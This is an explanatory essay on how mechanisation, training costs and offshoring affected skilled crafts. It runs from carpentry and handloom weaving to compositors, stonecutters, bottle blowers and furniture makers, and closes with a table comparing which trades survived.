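Mark Erlich, a former union leader, blames builders' hiring troubles largely on low pay. He calls "labor shortage" a "chronic cry for decades" and points out that builders always seem to find enough people to finish the job.

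The American deportation study gives him some support. Builders lost a large part of their workforce, yet by the third year construction pay had risen by only 4.6% relative to other local pay, and half of that was because other wages fell. Builders built less rather than raise pay much. One possible reason, which Howard and colleagues mention but don't test, is that an employer who raises pay for new recruits has to raise it for everyone. If a builder has ten carpenters at $30 an hour and needs to offer $32 to attract an eleventh, total pay rises from $300 to $352 an hour, so the eleventh carpenter costs $52 an hour. The builder may sincerely complain that nobody can be hired at $30 and still have good reason not to offer $32.

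Better pay also seems to attract beginners. The number of apprentices in German bakery shops fell steeply, but bakeries have signed many more in the last two years. Their trade association credits much higher apprentice pay, along with an advertising campaign and recruits from countries such as Vietnam.

Erlich's reply works less well for highly skilled carpenters. A raise can bring a former carpenter back from a warehouse job within weeks, but it can't produce someone who cuts stairs unless that person's training began years ago. Erlich himself says non-union firms never worked out how to provide that training. A small contractor who spends $20,000 training a carpenter can lose that carpenter to a rival who spent nothing and offers $2 an hour more. The raise comes to about $4,000 a year, so the rival would take five years to spend as much as the first contractor spent on training. Union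 training funds used to solve this by making every unionised contractor pay.

The training that survives is often narrow. In the 1980s, the non-union employers' programme taught a recruit a single task, such as framing or building forms. Michael Weinstein, who became a union apprentice in 1972, thought he would have been a much better carpenter had he started ten years earlier, before contractors began quickly classing people as one kind of worker. Framers paid by the piece often burned out after ten or fifteen years. Some joined the union in their thirties to learn the rest of the trade, but most left the industry or tried to work for themselves.

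### When beginners' work disappears

Machines that take over simple tasks can cut off the supply of experts in the same way. Carpenters building concrete formwork in Massachusetts, for example, used to make new forms for every floor. From the 1970s, they built one set, which a crane lifted up the building. Bob Bryant, a union carpenter, estimated that a job in Cambridge in 1983 took 30 to 35 carpenters nine months, when it would once have taken 135 of them nearly two years. By his estimate, the new method needed roughly a tenth of the labour, in a branch of the trade where many young carpenters started.

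An apprentice's simple work helps pay for training. Suppose a firm pays an apprentice $18 an hour for sawing and carrying worth $16. Training then costs the firm $2 an hour, or about $4,000 a year. If a machine takes over half of that work, the apprentice's work is worth only $8 an hour and the cost rises to about $20,000 a year. The machine makes experts more productive, but it also gives the firm a strong reason to stop training new ones.

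In Germany, a shortage of journeymen can lead to a shortage of masters, because a master craftsperson normally has to qualify as a journeyman first. KOFA finds that masters are scarcest in the trades that have been short of journeymen for years.

When firms cut training, the number of skilled workers falls slowly. In a hypothetical town with 100 experts, two or three retire each year and the same number of apprentices replace them. If firms halve their training, the town still has about 94 experts after five years and 88 after ten, so hardly anyone would notice at first. Even if demand didn't grow, the remaining experts' pay would probably rise and customers would wait longer.

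## Crafts that machines or imports did displace

Carpentry survived, so it is a slightly unfair test of the forecasts. A trade that disappears leaves no workers to interview and no pay figures to update, and studying only the survivors understates the danger machines pose to craftspeople. The pessimistic forecasts were right for several well-documented crafts.

### Pulley blocks and cotton cloth

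Around 1800, a large sailing warship needed roughly a thousand wooden pulley blocks to handle its ropes, and skilled men made them. In the first years of the century, the Royal Navy installed a line of machines designed by the engineer Marc Brunel at Portsmouth dockyard, each of which did one step of the work. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) quotes the historian Joseph Roe, who wrote that with the machines ten unskilled men could do the work of 110 skilled ones.

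To keep 110 people busy, the Navy would have had to order eleven times as many blocks. But it bought blocks to fit out ships, so it had little reason to order more just because they were cheaper. Roe's figure describes what the machines could do and doesn't show how many men the dockyard dismissed, but the old craft had no obvious way to recover.

Handloom weavers gained from machines at first, because mechanical spinning gave them plenty of cheap yarn. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, about 43,000 by 1850 and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. Power looms eventually replaced the handlooms, but weavers' pay had collapsed earlier. In Bolton it fell from about 25 shillings a week in 1805 to about nine in 1820, when Britain still had far more handlooms than power looms. Plain weaving was quick to learn, so newcomers crowded into the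 trade and drove down pay.

Total employment in weaving could rise even as hand weavers lost their jobs. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, quotes the inventor Charles Babbage, who saw that the power-loom factories were creating jobs but admitted that they were hiring different people. In the case he examined, about 2,000 hand weavers had lost their work. Tending a power loom took less strength, so the factories could employ women and teenagers.

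### Compositors, stonecutters and bottle blowers

The American economist George Barnett studied how four machines affected three unionised trades. He counted it as a loss when a machine reduced the extra pay a craftsman earned for his skill, even if the man found another job.

The printers did best. Until the late 1880s, compositors picked up metal letters one at a time, much as they had in the sixteenth century. A linotype operator typed at a keyboard and the machine cast whole lines of type, so one operator did the work of four compositors. By 1904 about 7,500 linotypes were running in the United States and Canada. Barnett allowed for shift work, which gave each machine an average of one and a half operators, and for a working day of eight hours instead of ten:

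7,500 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 36,000 compositors' work

Far fewer compositors lost their jobs. By 1895, 293 typesetting machines had cut the number of printers in 15 New York offices from 1,512 to 968, or by fewer than two per machine. The next year or so was hard, especially for older men who couldn't type fast enough, and some of them left the trade. But cheaper typesetting led publishers to print bigger newspapers and more books, which from 1897 created more work than the machines removed. In the ten largest American cities, a compositor earned about 40 cents an hour by day in 1891, and a linotype operator earned 51 cents in 1904.

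Employers first tried to run linotypes with cheaper, untrained people, but gave up. An operator needed almost everything a compositor knew and had to use it faster, and the machine was too expensive for a slow operator. The printers' union insisted that its members run the linotypes, but offices without a union also hired trained printers, so the union's strength can't fully explain why trained printers got the work. The skill eventually lost its value when computers replaced linotypes. *The New York Times* set its last linotype edition in 1978, before switching to computers.

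Stonecutters fared much worse. The stone-planer smoothed limestone blocks and cut mouldings that men had made with hammer and chisel. By 1915 about 1,000 planers were at work in the United States, each doing the work of seven or eight stonecutters. The price of Indiana limestone set in place in Chicago fell from $1.85 to about $1.12 a cubic foot between the late 1880s and 1913. But builders did not buy more stone, because concrete and terracotta were competing for the same jobs. Barnett estimated that planers and other new tools had displaced about half of the country's 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters by 1915.

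The planer also moved work from cities to quarry towns, because city contractors could now order stone already cut to shape. From 1900 to 1908 the stonecutters' union tried to keep machine-cut stone out of cities that had no planers, but its members near the quarries wanted the work and often cut the stone anyway.

The loss of half the trade hardly affected the pay of the remaining stonecutters. Linking Barnett's two pay series gives a rise of about 29% in their hourly wages between 1900 and 1914, compared with about 30% for granite cutters, whose stone the planer couldn't handle, and 42% for bricklayers. Strong local alliances between building unions helped to hold up the rate. Many stonecutters had always come from abroad, so the trade could also shrink partly because fewer of them arrived.

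Bottle blowers faced two machines in quick succession. The first, a semi-automatic machine that spread from 1898, let two workers make 4,300 fruit jars a day, while three hand blowers made 3,600. It could make only wide-mouthed jars, and Americans were buying many more bottles of every kind. Most jar blowers switched to making other bottles, and the number of hand blowers rose from about 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905. Barnett attributes little of the increase in sales to the machine, because a jar is a small part of the price of the jam inside it.

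The Owens bottle machine, which came into use from 1905, sucked molten glass out of the furnace and needed only unskilled attendants. In 1906 the labour for a gross (144) of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents on the Owens machine and $1.47 by hand. *The Effects of Mechanization* (Jerome, 1934) reports that automatic bottle machines cut the labour needed by between 86 and 97%. American bottle output grew by about half between 1905 and 1924, but the number of hand blowers fell from 9,000 to about 1,000.

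The blowers' union accepted cuts in piece rates of 20% on many bottles in 1909, and further cuts in 1912 and 1914. In 1909 its leaders doubted that lower pay would hold off the machine for long, and agreed mainly to keep national wage talks with manufacturers from breaking down. Barnett found that the cuts had no appreciable effect on how much work the blowers lost. A hand blower earned about $7 a day in both 1907 and 1924, while union hourly rates in American trades generally more than doubled. Most of the remaining blowers made perfume and cologne bottles, which came in small batches and odd, decorative shapes.

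Barnett put the most weight on how much work a machine could do and how fast it spread through a trade. One worker with a linotype or a semi-automatic bottle machine did the work of four people, with a planer the work of eight, and with the latest Owens machine the work of eighteen. The machines that did the work of more people also did more damage. But the linotype and the semi-automatic bottle machine also needed skilled operators, so it is unclear from these four cases whether a machine's output or its need for skill mattered more.

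### Deskilling inside and outside the factory

In 1894 Congress ordered a survey of hand and machine production. Government agents recorded each task that old-fashioned workshops and modern factories performed to make the same several hundred products, and who did it. Atack, Margo and Rhode matched 4,405 tasks that both kinds of workplace performed. They counted a task as deskilled if semi-skilled and unskilled workers did a larger share of it in the factory. By that test, 36% of the tasks were deskilled and under 3% gained skill.

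In a simple comparison, steam and water power account for only about 7% of the deskilling. Factory owners chose which tasks to mechanise, which could distort this estimate. To correct for that, a team member who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs that described each task by whether machines could do them by 1900. Machines could do "cutting" and "sewing" by then, for example, but not "overseeing". The correction raised the share to about 15%.

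How finely the factory divided the work mattered more. In the workshops one person often did most of the steps, while factory workers typically did very few, and this difference accounts for about 40% of the deskilling. Something similar had happened in carpentry when contractors hired inexperienced men to nail up ready-made trim. Atack and colleagues present this result as a correlation, and the machines may explain some of it, since owners who bought a row of special-purpose machines had good reason to assign one to each worker.

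The survey probably exaggerates the typical change, because its agents looked for the most advanced factories and the most primitive workshops. The 36% also excludes more than 3,000 tasks that existed only in the factories, including running the steam engines. Some of these tasks required skill.

*Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) uses census records to track skilled manual workers across the United States. Their share of the manufacturing workforce fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910, much as Ure had forecast. But they made up about 12% of all American workers in both years, with a dip to 9% in 1880. Because the labour force more than quadrupled, the country had several times as many skilled manual workers in 1910 as in 1850. Manufacturing grew fast enough to employ more of them even as their share fell, and other parts of the economy employed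 them too.

This is the best evidence that the forecasters were wrong about skilled manual work as a whole, but it has two weaknesses. The census recorded job titles, so a man who only nailed up trim could still appear as a carpenter. The totals also don't show what happened to individuals, such as a shoemaker who lost his trade in 1870 and gained nothing when a young machinist was hired in 1900.

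### Furniture and the endangered crafts

Furniture makers used much the same skills as finish carpenters, but their products could be shipped. By 1900 American factories made most of the country's furniture. During the twentieth century much of the industry left cities such as Grand Rapids, Michigan, for towns in North Carolina and Virginia where wages were lower.

After 2000 furniture making moved abroad, at first mostly to China. American jobs in making furniture and related products fell from about 680,000 in 2000 to about 360,000 in 2010. The housing crash accounts for part of the fall, since the figure includes kitchen cabinets, but the jobs didn't return when house building recovered. The American government put duties on Chinese wooden bedroom furniture in the mid-2000s, and many importers switched to Vietnam. The forecast that cheap labour would replace skilled workers was largely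 correct for furniture, although the workers abroad also used modern machines.

The pay of factory woodworkers and carpenters has also diverged. Woodworkers earned a median of $45,310 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while carpenters earned $60,580, or 34% more. Woodworkers also earned slightly less than construction labourers and helpers. Working on site explains only part of the gap between woodworkers and carpenters, because many woodworkers now tend machines that they learned to use in a few months. New York's cabinetmakers and carpenters had similar training in the 1890s, so these simpler jobs are partly a result of moving the work into factories.

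Some crafts survive with only a few practitioners. Heritage Crafts, a British charity, has published a Red List of Endangered Crafts since 2017, and recent editions have classed well over a hundred crafts as endangered. Britain no longer has any makers of hand-stitched cricket balls, because firms moved the stitching to South Asia. Coopers, who make wooden barrels, lost their trade with brewers when beer moved to metal casks, but they still have work in Scotland, where the law requires whisky to mature in oak.

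For its Red List, the charity looks at whether enough people are learning a craft to keep it going, so a craft with a long queue of customers can still be in danger if its few makers can't afford to train anyone.

### What the casualties had in common

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the different outcomes.

| Craft | Machine took the expert's task | Sales grew enough to save the jobs | Work could move elsewhere | Standardised workplace | Market left for hand work | Outcome |
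|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth block makers, 1800s | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Tiny | Ten workers could replace 110 |
| Cotton handloom weavers, 1820s–1860s | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Tiny | Nearly all gone |
| Compositors, 1887–1904 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Hardly needed | Most kept skilled work |
| Stonecutters, 1900–1915 | Partly | No | Yes, to the quarries | Partly | Carving | About half gone |
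| Bottle blowers, 1905–1924 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Perfume bottles | About nine in ten gone |
| American furniture makers, 2000–2010 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Small | Nearly half the jobs gone |
| American site carpenters, 2000–2025 | Partly | No | Mostly not | No | Large, in renovation and fitted work | A quarter fewer full-time jobs, flat pay |

Nearly every craft kept a market for fine handwork, so such a market is a poor guide to a craft's chances. British law, for example, requires Harris tweed to be woven at home by islanders in the Outer Hebrides. This keeps some weavers employed, but far fewer than a quarter of a million. Carpenters are the exception, since people hire them to fit things into awkward old houses as well as to make beautiful things.

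Compositors and bottle blowers are the most useful comparison. Both worked indoors in standardised workplaces, and Americans were buying more of what both produced. Operating a linotype required a compositor's knowledge, but operating the Owens machine did not require a blower's. This is what Autor and Thompson's expertise model would predict. Demand also mattered, but its effect depended on how much labour the machine saved. Bottle sales grew by half, which could not make up for a machine that let one person do the work of eighteen.

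Furniture makers and site carpenters used similar skills and materials. The main difference was that carpenters had to work at the customer's house, which protected them from factories abroad. Working on site does not protect a trade from every change, though. Plasterers also had to work on site, in rooms that were never quite alike, and drywall still took nearly all their work on new walls. Stonecutters were tied to local building until the planer made it cheaper to cut stone at the quarry. Baumol was right that nobody can play a quintet faster, but a studio could record one and send the recording to every cinema in the country. According to Jerome, talking films with recorded music cut the number of musicians in American cinemas by about half.

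The features that best separate these crafts are therefore whether a machine still needs the expert and whether the work is tied to a place. Seven cases can't establish much more than that. With five features and only seven crafts, several explanations would fit equally well, and most of the entries are judgements, like the labels Frey and Osborne's experts gave to 70 occupations. The sample is also skewed. Historians remember the handloom weavers because their fall was so dramatic, and the trades Barnett studied had some of the oldest and strongest unions in the United States.

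A fairer test would list trades before anyone knew which would last, then follow all of them. Bessen did this with the occupations in the 1950 American census, but counted an occupation as lost only if it had vanished completely. By that standard, bottle blowing would count as having survived the Owens machine, because a thousand people were still doing it.
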